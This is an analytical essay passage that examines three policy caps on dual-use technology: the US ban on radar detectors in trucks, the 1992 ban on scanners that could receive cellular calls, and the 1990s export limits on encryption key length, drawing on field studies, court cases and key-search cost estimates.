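The argument requires all six conditions to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If, for illustration, each condition had an 80% chance of being true and the six were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. For the whole argument to be 80% likely, each condition would have to be about 96% likely.

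The real conditions depend on one another, and some are more doubtful than others. Anyone could check the first two by the roadside, and physics supports the third and the last. The fourth and fifth, that drivers would give up their detectors and would then slow down, account for most of the doubt. If those two were each 50% likely and the other four were each 95% likely, multiplying the six probabilities would give about 20%, and better evidence for the other four would raise that only slightly.

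To estimate the benefit, FHWA multiplied the number of commercial vehicle crashes in 1990 by the share in which speed was a factor and by the estimated share in which the driver had a detector. It assumed that the ban would make every injury in those crashes one level less severe on a standard scale and turn a third of the deaths into incapacitating injuries. It did not assume that there would be fewer crashes. FHWA put the total benefit at $68 million, 4.5 times the cost. In judging the cost to manufacturers, it noted that they should be able to sell more of the devices police use to find detectors.

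This calculation assumes that the fourth and fifth conditions hold, because it counts a benefit from the ban in every speeding crash that involved a detector. The court acknowledged that the agency had no evidence for the assumption of one severity level. It upheld the rule because it had to decide only whether the agency had acted arbitrarily, and the law did not require proof that detectors cause accidents. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the ban worked.

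RADAR also objected that banning detectors only in trucks would make trucks slower than the cars around them. Opponents of truck speed limiters make a similar objection. Older studies described in a Federal Highway Administration review give the concern some support, since they found that crash rates were lowest for vehicles travelling near the average speed. But the Sixth Circuit pointed out that RADAR also denied that detectors made truck drivers speed. If they don't, banning them cannot make trucks slower.

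### What the field studies measured

The evidence for the second condition is good. *Radar detector use and speeds in Maryland and Virginia* (Freedman, Williams and colleagues, 1990) recorded speeds and detector use at four rural interstate sites, in one state where detectors were legal and one where they were not. Of the tractor-trailers with detectors, 35% were exceeding 65 mph and 7% were exceeding 70 mph, compared with 15% and 2% of those without. The insurers' institute found a smaller gap in its study of seven states, where 28% of trucks with detectors and 18% of trucks without were exceeding 65 mph.

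A second kind of study compared the same traffic with and without a police radar signal. For the federal government, Pezoldt and Brackett (1988), in *The Impact of Radar Detectors on Highway Traffic Safety*, measured the speeds of more than 30,000 vehicles on 118 stretches of road in four states. They sent out two unmarked cars about five miles apart. Both measured oncoming traffic with radar guns retuned to a frequency that detectors could not receive, but the second car also transmitted an ordinary police radar signal. Most drivers passed both cars within minutes, so the main difference between the two measurements was the presence of a signal that detectors could receive.

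| Share exceeding 65 mph on the fastest interstates | Trucks, no signal | Trucks, signal | Cars, no signal | Cars, signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 4.1% | 2.0% | 35.6% | 40.3% |
| New York | 8.6% | 4.6% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| Texas | 22.9% | 4.3% | 45.3% | 32.8% |
| New Mexico | 39.5% | 21.4% | 54.2% | 39.8% |

Trucks slowed in all four states, and cars slowed in three. In Ohio, more cars exceeded 65 mph when the signal was on, which Pezoldt and Brackett could not fully explain. On many smaller roads, the signal made no measurable difference.

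The same two researchers had tried the method a year earlier on 1,066 miles of Texas highway, all with a 55 mph limit. *The Influence of Radar Detectors on Texas Highway Traffic Speeds* (Pezoldt and Brackett, 1987) reports a sample of 11,437 vehicles, a quarter of them trucks. The share of trucks exceeding 65 mph was 16.5% without a radar signal and 5.5% with one. Not all of the drivers who slowed had detectors. Some may have heard a warning over Citizens Band radio from a driver who had one, so a single detector could alert many truck drivers.

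These studies show convincingly that detectors help many speeding drivers slow down before an officer can catch them. This does not make driving safer, because most roads usually have no radar. The slowing also does not last. In another experiment, a police radar signal reduced the share of vehicles travelling more than 10 mph over the limit from 42% to 28%, but a mile later the share was back up to 38%.

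### Why fast detector owners do not prove that a ban slows them

In *Radar Detectors and Speeds in Maryland and Virginia*, Ciccone, Goodson and Pollner (1987) concluded from similar tests that detectors were making American traffic faster. This kind of test can't show that, because people who like to drive fast have the most reason to buy a detector and might drive just as fast without one.

The effect of a ban depends on whether detectors lead drivers to speed or fast drivers simply buy detectors, and the roadside figures are consistent with both. As a rough illustration, 40 of 100 tractor-trailers would have detectors if they were as common as in the seven eastern states. At the speeds from Maryland and Virginia, 14 of those 40 and 9 of the other 60 would exceed 65 mph, a total of 23. If detectors cause the whole difference, a ban that removed every one of them would reduce the 23 to 15.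 If fast drivers simply buy detectors, the total would still be 23 after the ban, at least until police had ticketed enough of them to change their habits.

Self-selection can also mislead in the other direction. In a 1987 telephone survey, detector owners reported driving 233,933 miles between accidents, compared with 174,554 for non-owners. A critic at the insurers' institute replied that the two groups differed in age, sex, income and annual mileage, and that the useful question was how often the owners would have crashed without their detectors.

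Giving detectors to a random half of a group of drivers and later comparing crash records would settle whether detectors affect safety. Pezoldt and Brackett considered this but judged it too costly and ethically fraught. In their federal report, they advised the government not to fund more research because the effect on safety might be too small to justify the expense. They still thought detectors did harm, since police rely on drivers believing there are more patrols than there are. That seems plausible, but they had not measured it.

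### Whether drivers gave up their detectors

The fourth condition had evidence against it from the start. One study by the insurers' institute found that trucks in Virginia, where detectors were illegal, were more likely to carry them than trucks in Maryland, where they were legal. A later study found slightly lower use in states with bans. FHWA argued that a national ban would be different, because a long-distance driver had little reason to remove a detector for the few miles in a state that prohibited it. Police officers interviewed for the Texas study similarly thought that state bans had some effect on car drivers but little or none on truckers, and that only a broad national ban could work.

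This argument is reasonable, but it was a prediction. The studies FHWA relied on all came before the ban, so they cannot show whether truck drivers complied or slowed down. FHWA promised to monitor the ban's effects.

Virginia still prohibits detectors in every vehicle. The Code of Virginia's *Radar detectors; demerit points not to be awarded* makes it illegal to use or sell one, or to drive a vehicle that contains one, and the prosecution need not show that the device was on or working. A driver has a defence if the detector had no power source and was out of reach. The penalty is mild, with no points on the driver's licence. An officer who takes the device as evidence must eventually return it, so a driver who pays the fine can go on using the same detector.

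Virginia and the District of Columbia are the only places in the United States that ban radar detectors in all vehicles, according to *Are radar detectors illegal?*, a guide by the retailer BlackboxMyCar. The guide also lists the federal ban for heavy commercial vehicles as still in force. In Canada, every province and territory except British Columbia, Alberta and Saskatchewan bans detectors. In Europe, Germany prohibits drivers from using a detector or carrying one ready for use, while Britain allows both.

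### What police could use instead

Police could counter detectors without a ban. The cheapest way was to keep the same radar gun silent until a vehicle was close and then transmit for a moment, so that the detector sounded at about the time the officer got a reading. The burst can still warn drivers further back, but they get less notice than from a gun that transmits all the time. Opponents of detectors had worried that a sudden alarm would make drivers brake dangerously. When Pezoldt and Brackett switched on a signal without warning, few drivers braked, though a handful changed lanes abruptly and at least one braked very hard. Resident's *Why Radar Detectors Don’t Protect Drivers the Way They Think* (2026) points out that officers can also follow a car and match its speed, which gives a detector nothing to receive.

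Laser guns were a larger step because they measure speed with a narrow beam aimed at one vehicle, so little of the light reaches anyone else. Richardson (1992), in *Laser Technology in Traffic Enforcement*, describes a hand-held model that took a reading in a third of a second, and dates Colorado's first laser ticket to November 1991, two years before the federal ban. Police in Charleston County, South Carolina, compared laser with radar by alternating them on the same roads. They wrote 534 tickets with laser and 457 with radar, and the speeders they stopped with laser were four times as likely to have a detector.

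That last figure is the best evidence that the upgrade helped police catch drivers whom detectors had been protecting. The effect on total tickets is less certain, because tickets rose relative to traffic at only two of the three sites with traffic counts. A laser gun also needs a clear line of sight and an officer to aim it at each car.

Police can also buy receivers that pick up the faint radio signal many detectors give off. These receivers are useful only where detectors are banned. Detector makers have responded, and Speedway Media's *Radar Detector Laws in All 50 States (Full Driver’s Guide)* reports that modern detectors can stay hidden from the receivers.

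### Transmitters that turn detectors against their owners

An alternative to a ban is to leave detectors legal and trigger false alarms. For the Texas study, Pezoldt and Brackett hid 18 small battery-powered transmitters along ten miles of a two-lane road with heavy truck traffic. Where trucks could receive the signals, they averaged 58.2 mph and 27% of them exceeded 60 mph, compared with 61.1 mph and 45% elsewhere. Car speeds hardly changed. When the researchers returned two days later for a second survey, all 18 transmitters were gone. The researchers presumed that detector users had taken them.

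Kentucky tried a more durable version, using unmanned radar transmitters, on a dangerous stretch of Interstate 75. The first ones ran for about three months in 1986, until the Federal Communications Commission ruled that they broke its regulations. Congress had to grant an exemption. Kentucky Transportation Research Program's *Evaluation of Unmanned Radar Installations* (1988) found that at one site about 900 fewer vehicles a day exceeded the limit by 15 mph, roughly 3% of the traffic in that direction. Average speeds fell by less than 2 mph, and only vehicles with detectors slowed. Crashes also fell, but the state had begun diverting through trucks to another road in the same month, and the federal government concluded that it could not measure the safety benefit.

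Later trials had mixed results. The Maryland State Highway Administration's *Work Zone Safety Toolbox* cites reductions of 6% to 33% in the share of drivers travelling at least 10 mph over the limit. But New York's transport department found that regular drivers soon realised there were no police and ignored the signal, according to *Use of drone radar in work zones*, a page from the road builders' association ARTBA. In *Temporal Speed Reduction Effects of Drone Radar in Work Zones* (1993), a single transmitter had no effect once drivers knew what it was. Two together left drivers unsure whether one was real, and slowed trucks by 3 to 6 mph in most trials. The effect on trucks lasted throughout the three-hour test.

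Transmitters that set off false alarms in radar detectors probably work best when police also run some real patrols. They slow only drivers who have detectors or are following someone who does, so they become less useful as a ban takes more detectors off the road.

### Speed cameras

Cameras change the problem more than any of these measures because they can monitor a road all day without an officer. A detector or a map of camera sites may still help a driver brake for a fixed camera and speed up afterwards. Slowing only at the cameras doesn't work against average-speed cameras, which photograph number plates at two points and divide the distance between them by the time taken.

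The evidence for cameras is also much more direct than the six-step case for the detector ban, because researchers have counted crashes. A 2010 Cochrane review found 28 such studies, all of which reported fewer crashes near cameras after they were installed. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. The reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best. Authorities also often install cameras after an unusually bad year, so crashes would probably have fallen anyway. A 2014 meta-analysis by Alena Høye estimated that fixed cameras reduced crashes by about 20% and average-speed cameras by about 30%, though only five studies of average-speed cameras were available.

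The obstacle is mostly political. In May 2024, 19 states had laws permitting speed cameras and nine had laws prohibiting them, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association's *Speed and Red Light Cameras*. By comparison, only one state bans radar detectors in cars.

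## The US ban on scanners that could hear mobile phone calls

In the 1980s and most of the 1990s, American mobile phones typically sent speech as ordinary FM radio, without encryption. Urgent Communications' *Much ado about wireless telephone privacy* describes this as broadcasting "in the clear", because anyone with a receiver for those frequencies could hear the voices. In 1992 Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to keep radio scanners that could receive these calls off the market. Callers and their phone companies could strengthen their defences by scrambling or encrypting the calls.

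A scanner steps through a list of frequencies and stops when it finds a signal. Hobbyists and newspapers used scanners to follow police and fire radio. Scanners could also pick up cellular phone calls, which used frequencies in the 800 MHz band. Some old television sets could receive the calls too, because the band had once carried the highest television channels. Eavesdroppers could not easily choose whose call they heard, but a Los Angeles radio reporter who tried it picked up one complete conversation after another, between lawyers and clients, husbands and wives, and film stars and their agents.

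### Why phone companies did not encrypt calls

The House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986) records that a House subcommittee began hearings in September 1985 on a bill to outlaw the interception of mobile calls. Philip Quigley ran PacTel Mobile, then the country's largest cellular company, with 35,000 customers. He testified that no encryption was available for mobile calls. After meeting with Motorola, he estimated that encryption would arrive in about five years and cost each user about $500. He wanted Congress to outlaw eavesdropping and the FCC to limit the frequencies that scanners could receive.

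Quigley also expected the industry to have almost two million subscribers and $2 billion in revenue within five years. At $500 each, encryption for all of them would have cost about $1 billion, or half a year's revenue. For PacTel's customers in 1985, it would have cost $17.5 million. Adding encryption to phones already in use would therefore have become much more expensive the longer the industry waited, unless the price per phone fell as fast as the number of phones grew.

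Scramblers were already on sale. The House Judiciary Committee printed a list, apparently submitted for the scanner maker Regency Electronics, of firms selling them for cellular phones at prices starting from $125, $250 and $800. Regency had as much interest in pointing to scramblers as Quigley had in asking for a law, but their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most of the listed units used voice inversion, which subtracts each speech frequency from a fixed one. If the fixed frequency is 3,300 Hz, a 500 Hz tone comes out at 2,800 Hz. The result is gibberish to a casual listener, but anyone with a matching circuit can reverse it.

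A scrambler also works only with matching equipment to unscramble the call. About 85% of cellular calls went to or came from an ordinary landline, so a customer who spent $125 on a scrambler still needed the person on the landline to have a matching unit or the phone company to install one in its network. The phone companies could have protected everyone's calls, at least against casual listeners, but they would have had to pay for the equipment.

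The subcommittee's chairman, Robert Kastenmeier, suggested to Quigley that a company should try to prevent easy interception before relying on the government. Quigley replied that it was very difficult to protect a radio signal by technical means. A representative of AT&T called encryption an extra that users could supply themselves, and a lawyer for Southwestern Bell thought it was too early to consider encryption, given the cost and the criminal penalties in the bill. A group of radio listeners' clubs argued instead that the law should treat a radio call as private only if it was encrypted.

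These witnesses gave commercial and technical reasons, and did not blame pressure from any government agency. The Justice Department's position, if anything, favoured encryption. It wanted the law to treat the radio part of a cordless phone call as private only if the call was encrypted. It supported requiring police to get a wiretap order to intercept cellular calls and outlawing devices made for intercepting them, but doubted that a broad ban on deliberate listening could be enforced.

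### From a ban on listening to a ban on equipment

The 1986 privacy act made it a crime to intercept a cellular call. According to the House Commerce Committee's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999), a report on a later bill, it also prohibited making, selling or possessing devices "primarily useful" for secret interception if they travelled through interstate mail. Ordinary scanners had many other uses, so this wording did little to stop their sale. Kastenmeier had said during the hearings that he did not intend to outlaw the manufacture of scanners. By 1992, more than 22 brands of scanner could receive cellular calls.

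Congress then banned the equipment in the *Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1992), a law mostly about premium-rate phone lines. Within 180 days, the FCC had to stop approving any scanner that could receive cellular frequencies, be readily altered by a user to do so, or be fitted with a decoder that turned digital cellular signals into speech. A year after that, nobody was allowed to make such a scanner in the United States or import one for use there.

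The same section required the FCC to report on security features for analogue and digital radio, including the cost of deploying them widely. The report was due on 1 June 1993, about five weeks after the deadline for the FCC to stop approving the scanners. Congress had therefore committed to restricting scanners before it had the report on security features.

The rules did not apply to equipment already in the country. The FCC's *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) changed them again, so which rules applied to a scanner, if any, depended on its age.

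| When the scanner was made or imported | Federal requirements |
|---|---|
| Before 26 April 1994 | If already approved, shops could go on selling it and owners could go on using it |
| From then until October 1999 | It must not receive cellular frequencies or be easy to alter so that it does |
| After 25 October 1999 | It must also reject cellular signals strongly, keep its tuning circuits out of reach, probably stop working if someone tampers with it, and carry a warning label |

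Dealers used the exemption as a selling point. Five months after the cut-off, an advertisement in Popular Communications (1994), a radio hobby magazine, told readers that scanners already in the country "may be sold without restriction" and urged them to hurry. The advertisement's key noted that some models were blocked from cellular frequencies "but can be restored".

### What the ban had in its favour

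The ban was quick and cheap. Legal manufacture ended 18 months after the president signed the law, and no phone company or customer had to replace anything. Every scanner kept off the market made all analogue callers a little safer, whereas a scrambler protected only those who bought one. The House Commerce Committee's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1998* (1998) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expected the regulations under a later plan to extend the ban to cost the government less than $500,000 and industry far less than $100 million.

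Lawful users also lost almost nothing. Quigley told Congress that the cellular frequencies carried only cellular calls, so a scanner that skipped them could still receive police, fire and aircraft radio. Few caps on dual-use equipment can separate harmful from legitimate use so cleanly. Manufacturers already needed FCC approval to sell a scanner, so the agency could block banned models before they went on sale.

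The best argument for the ban is that it could serve as a temporary measure, protecting the phones people already owned until they replaced them. Encryption would not have protected those phones. Speed is a weaker argument for the ban, because if Quigley's estimate was right, encryption would have been ready in about 1990, two years before Congress acted.

### The Gingrich call

On 21 December 1996, Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, held a conference call with other Republican leaders about an ethics case against him. Congressman John Boehner joined from a mobile phone in his car in Florida, according to the appeals court that later heard a lawsuit over the recording of the call (D.C. Circuit, 2007). John and Alice Martin, a school custodian and a teacher's aide who were Christmas shopping in Florida, heard the call on a police scanner in their car and recorded it.

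The trade publication RCR Wireless reported that Gingrich and the others were using wired phones, but the Martins could hear them too because Boehner's mobile phone carried the whole conversation. Paying for a scrambler on his own line would not have helped Gingrich, because Boehner's analogue phone would still have exposed everyone on the call.

The Los Angeles Times article *Florida Couple Say They Recorded Gingrich's Call* reported that John Martin had bought the 200-channel scanner from Radio Shack that autumn, and that it had picked up mobile calls before. An ordinary customer had therefore been able to buy a working scanner from a national electronics chain more than two years after the ban on manufacture and import took effect. The scanner could have been old stock, someone could have altered it, or the manufacturer could have blocked the cellular frequencies badly. *Cell phone snooping*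 (Thompson, 1997) describes it as "allegedly unmodified" and notes that the FBI examined it to find out whether it had been altered.

The Martins pleaded guilty in April 1997 to intercepting the call. The Justice Department's *Martins Plead Guilty and Are Sentenced in Cell Phone Case* (1997) records that they were fined $500 each. The maximum penalty was a $5,000 fine, with no prison term. The case was unusually easy to prosecute because the couple had described their actions at a press conference. Thompson found that many scanner enthusiasts admitted regularly listening to mobile calls, but that the government had prosecuted very few people. A scanner only receives, so callers can't tell that someone is listening. Prosecutors also had to prove that the listener had intercepted the call on purpose.

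The Martins had given the tape to Jim McDermott, the senior Democrat on the House ethics committee, and Boehner sued him for letting reporters hear it. A federal judge first dismissed the suit, ruling that the First Amendment protected the disclosure of a matter of public significance (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press). In May 2007 the full appeals court ruled for Boehner. According to Roll Call (2007), the court relied on McDermott's duty of confidentiality as a member of the ethics committee and largely set aside how the Martins had obtained the tape. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, leaving McDermott owing $60,000 in damages plus legal costs (Los Angeles Times, *McDermott loses suit over recording*).

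The lawsuit may have made politicians more careful with leaked tapes, but it offered little protection to ordinary callers. It ended almost 11 years after the call, and its outcome depended on a duty that few recipients of such a recording would have. The Martins' ability to intercept the call at all is better evidence of how well the scanner ban worked.

### Tightening the ban

Six weeks after the call, a House subcommittee watched a demonstration of how easily someone could alter a shop-bought scanner to receive mobile calls. Under the FCC's definition, a scanner is too easy to alter if someone can do it by clipping the leads of a diode, fitting a jumper wire, swapping a plug-in chip, or entering a special access code. In 1999 the House Commerce Committee concluded that manufacturers were not building scanners that effectively prevented interception.

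The FCC's 1999 rules addressed several loopholes in the ban. The old definition of a scanner covered only receivers that scanned at least four frequencies, so manufacturers could avoid the ban by building ones that scanned fewer. The new rules lowered the minimum to two. The FCC also tightened its definition of test equipment so that sellers could not use the label for ordinary scanners, and it stopped releasing circuit diagrams that might help people alter scanners. Anyone who altered a scanner to receive cellular calls now counted as its manufacturer, even if the scanner was old enough to be exempt.

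New scanners also had to reject cellular signals by at least 38 decibels, whatever frequency the user tuned to. That is a reduction in power by a factor of

$$10^{38/10} \approx 6{,}300$$

In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so such a scanner would have to be about 79 times closer to a phone to hear it equally well. A scanner that could otherwise have picked up a phone from a mile away would have to be within about 20 metres. This was a much stronger cap than the original, but it came five years after the first ban on manufacture, and older scanners remained in use.

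A bill introduced in Congress soon after the Gingrich call would have extended the ban to a wide range of frequencies used by newer mobile services and made it a crime merely to listen to a signal meant for someone else (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1997). Police, fire and ambulance services used many of the same frequencies, so the bill would have restricted newspapers and hobbyists much more than the 1992 ban did. Limiting the ban to mobile calls, which had been easy with cellular frequencies, became harder as mobile services spread to shared ones.

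### Digital phones

Digital phones turn speech into a stream of bits, which an FM receiver cannot turn back into speech. A listener needs equipment that can follow how the network divides the radio channel among callers and then decode the bits. Some digital networks also encrypted calls, though export rules and deliberately weakened ciphers limited that protection.

In 1999 the House Commerce Committee compared the cost of intercepting analogue and digital calls. Equipment to intercept an analogue call cost about $200, while equipment for a digital call cost $10,000 to $30,000, or 50 to 150 times as much. Digital calls could still be intercepted, as the committee acknowledged, and a spy might pay that price. But the switch to digital put interception beyond the reach of almost everyone who had been doing it for fun.

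Carriers also had commercial reasons to switch to newer digital services, which could combine calls with paging, messages and caller identification on one handset. But the switch was slow, and most cellular service was still analogue in early 1999, when more than 68 million Americans subscribed to mobile services. As customers replaced their phones and carriers closed the analogue networks, ordinary scanners could pick up fewer calls and eventually none.

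There seems to be no count of how many people listened before and after the ban, so its exact effect is unknown. It probably stopped some people who bought a new scanner and never altered it. The exempt stock, the easy alterations and the Martins' purchase suggest that it did not stop anyone keen to listen. A fifty-fold increase in cost explains the end of casual eavesdropping much better than the ban, which had left $200 equipment available.

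The ban may have done more good for digital calls. Congress prohibited scanners that could take digital decoders before cheap decoders existed, so shops had no old stock to sell and hobbyists were not already using them. The committee's 1999 bill was partly meant to keep a market for such equipment from developing. The complexity of digital signals would probably have kept prices high for some years anyway, but a ban on mass-market decoders could have made that protection last longer. The scanner rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in April 2025, under *Scanning receivers and frequency converters used with scanning receivers*.

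## Key-length limits on exported encryption

Encryption makes an intercepted phone call or email useless to anyone without the key, and by the 1990s companies could add it cheaply to phones and software. But the US government limited how strong the encryption in exported products could be. For mass-market software, the limit was usually on key length, and from 1992 to 1996 it was 40 bits.

### Keys and exhaustive search

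A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, that controls how a program scrambles a message. In the ciphers that the limit mainly covered, the same key also unscrambles it. Someone without the key can try every possible key until one produces readable text, which cryptographers call exhaustive search or brute force. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. Going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies it by

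$$\frac{2^{56}}{2^{40}} = 2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, demonstrated a machine that searched for 56-bit keys. Its target was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977 and that banks and software companies used widely. The machine was an ordinary PC connected to about 1,500 custom chips, on a budget of about $210,000. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), it found the key to a contest message in 56 hours and was testing 92.625 billion keys a second at the end. It was fairly lucky, because it had searched only a quarter of the possible keys. At its final speed, trying all of them would take

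$$\frac{2^{56}}{92.625 \times 10^{9}} \approx 778{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 9 \text{ days}$$

The same calculation for 40 bits gives about 12 seconds. A search succeeds halfway through on average, so the typical times are four and a half days and six seconds.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them at the EFF machine's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
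| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.3 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 420 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Key length is an easily checked proxy for a cipher's strength, but it sets only an upper limit on the work an attacker needs to do, because a badly designed cipher may have shortcuts. A given key length also provides less protection over time. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, a cipher in effect loses one bit of strength every 18 months.

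### From munitions licences to the 40-bit allowance

After the Second World War, the United States classed encryption as a munition. The State Department licensed exports on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Until 1983 every export needed its own licence. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, describes exceptions the government later made. Exported products designed only for banking could use encryption of any strength, and US-controlled companies abroad could usually get licences for products with strong encryption for their own use.

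In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if it used either of two named ciphers with a 40-bit key. The software had to prevent users from changing the cipher or lengthening the key, and it had to pass a test by correctly encrypting data from the State Department. Public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a key even if they have never communicated before, needs much longer keys because attackers have shortcuts against it. The government limited these keys to 512 bits.

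The National Research Council committee could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise. The government later changed the limit several times.

| From | What American companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| End of 1996 | 56-bit products, if the company promised to develop products with key recovery; any key length in products that already had it |
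| Late 1998 | 56-bit products without key recovery, after one government review |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, except to countries under sanctions |

### Clipper and key recovery

Key recovery, which officials first called key escrow, means that a third party keeps a copy of the key. The idea grew out of a plan AT&T announced in 1992 to sell a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. According to the National Research Council, the government responded partly to prevent a mass market in phones that police could not tap. In April 1993 the White House proposed that phones instead use the Clipper chip, which contained a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key and release it to police who had legal authority for a wiretap.

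The Clipper chip was an attempt to avoid choosing between weak encryption and encryption that police could not read. It offered callers strong protection against thieves and eavesdroppers, but they had to trust the government with their keys. Almost every written comment on the proposal opposed it, but the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. That May, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users encrypt their communications while blocking the government's access (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). Few companies bought the chip.

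The Clinton administration then tried to persuade companies to hold keys themselves or leave them with private agents, and used the export limit as leverage. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years. The White House statement said each company would get a six-month licence, renewable only if it met milestones for building key recovery into its products. By the end of 1997, forty companies had submitted plans.

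A group of leading cryptographers concluded in 1997 that encryption systems with key recovery were inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use than those without it. Anyone who broke into a store of keys, or bribed its staff, could read the messages of everyone whose keys it held.

### The government's case

The Bureau of Export Administration took over commercial encryption licensing in 1996. Its report *Encryption (Section 742.15)* gives the official reasons for the controls. Encryption could hide the communications of "terrorists, drug smugglers, or others intent on taking hostile action" against the United States, and its spread would make it harder for the government to get information vital to national security. A classified FBI report of 1992 had warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities".

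Senior intelligence officials accepted that the spread of encryption would eventually reduce what they could intercept, and the National Research Council committee understood the main purpose of the controls as delaying that spread. A second purpose was to inform the government about new products, since a company that wanted a licence had to describe its encryption.

Delaying the use of encryption altogether was worth more to the NSA than keeping it weak, because even 40-bit encryption, though easy to break for a single message, hindered the scanning of bulk traffic. An intelligence agency that scans large volumes of traffic has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau point out in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that encryption of any strength on even a few per cent of the world's communications would have been a formidable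 barrier to this. At six seconds per key, the EFF machine could have opened about 14,500 messages with 40-bit keys in a day, which is plenty for a criminal investigation but very little for an agency sifting through millions.

The policing argument justified export limits less well, because Americans could legally buy and use any encryption in the United States. The limits could hinder domestic criminals only indirectly, by discouraging companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products. In September 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate that products sold in the United States should also have to include key recovery. Gore said that this was the FBI's view and not a change in the administration's policy.

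The government also denied that foreign companies could fill the gap. A 1995 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate, and the Bureau of Export Administration considered American products better on the whole. Outsiders could not easily challenge this, because President Clinton's order of November 1996 exempted encryption from the usual legal rules on foreign availability, on the grounds that the facts could not be disclosed to the public or a court without revealing secrets. The government could therefore keep the controls even where an equal product was on sale abroad.

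### How short 40 bits was

In 1992 a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to a test order sent through the exportable version of Netscape's web browser. It took him eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. By January 1997 it took only 3.5 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

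*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated what such searches would cost with better equipment. A programmable chip on a $400 card would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at eight cents per key if it ran continuously for three years. A company that spent $300,000 on custom chips could find a 40-bit key in a fifth of a second and a 56-bit DES key in three hours. The paper concluded that 40-bit keys gave virtually no protection and that 56-bit keys were increasingly inadequate.

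"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) recommended keys of at least 75 bits to protect against well-funded companies and intelligence agencies. Data that had to stay secret for 20 years needed longer keys, because attackers' computing power was expected to double every 18 months and each doubling required one more bit. The paper rounded the resulting 13 or so doublings up to 14 extra bits and recommended 90-bit keys for new systems.

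IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), a notice about the study, says that the Business Software Alliance, a software industry group with an interest in the result, hired the seven experts and that they apparently wrote the study after a one-day meeting. The study also overestimated how quickly custom chips could find a key for a given budget. The EFF machine cost 70% as much as the study's $300,000 example but needed four and a half days on average, which makes it about 25 times slower for the money. But a 25-fold error corresponds to less than five bits of key length, so correcting it would have lowered the sensible minimum only from 75 bits to about 70, still far above the export limit.

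Officials overestimated how hard it was to break encryption. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break one message. Crowell answered, "64 bits, 7,000 years." The code-breaking machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) could have tried every 64-bit key in 6.3 years, and $3 million would have paid for at least a dozen of them, enough to finish in about six months. Crowell's figure may have been right for a Cray, but general-purpose computers are poorly suited to searching for keys. In early 1998, a Justice Department official told senators that breaking one 56-bit message had taken 14,000 PCs four months, and that the FBI did not have such resources. EFF said it built its machine to answer such claims.

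### A limit on protection

Because the limit applied to a protective technology, it left users of exported software exposed to thieves as well as to the NSA. Thieves faced no similar limit, since searching for keys didn't require an export licence. For people protecting their data, this was close to the worst case in the earlier zero-day comparison, where only the defender obeys the cap.

Police and intelligence agencies were also defenders, since they worked to prevent terrorism and other crimes, and the same limit helped them. The policy reduced one group of defenders' protection to preserve another's access to encrypted data. The cap was also unusual because complying with it saved users almost no computing. Stronger encryption already existed, and Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

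The export limit also weakened products inside the United States, where the law allowed keys of any length. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many built only the version they could export. Even when a strong version existed, people often used the weak one. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but it limited the downloadable version to exportable strength because foreigners could download it too. Many more Americans used the downloadable version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped version 4 of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council committee expected that many would not.

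Some of the harm fell on products that the government had not meant to restrict. The rules were lenient toward security products like Kerberos, which checks the identity of people who log in to a network. But Kerberos could also encrypt data, so most sites that distributed it removed all of its encryption code, including the part that checked identities. The committee also heard of a multinational company whose customer support office in China was broken into by intruders who apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but export rules had hampered this because a Chinese company owned the site.

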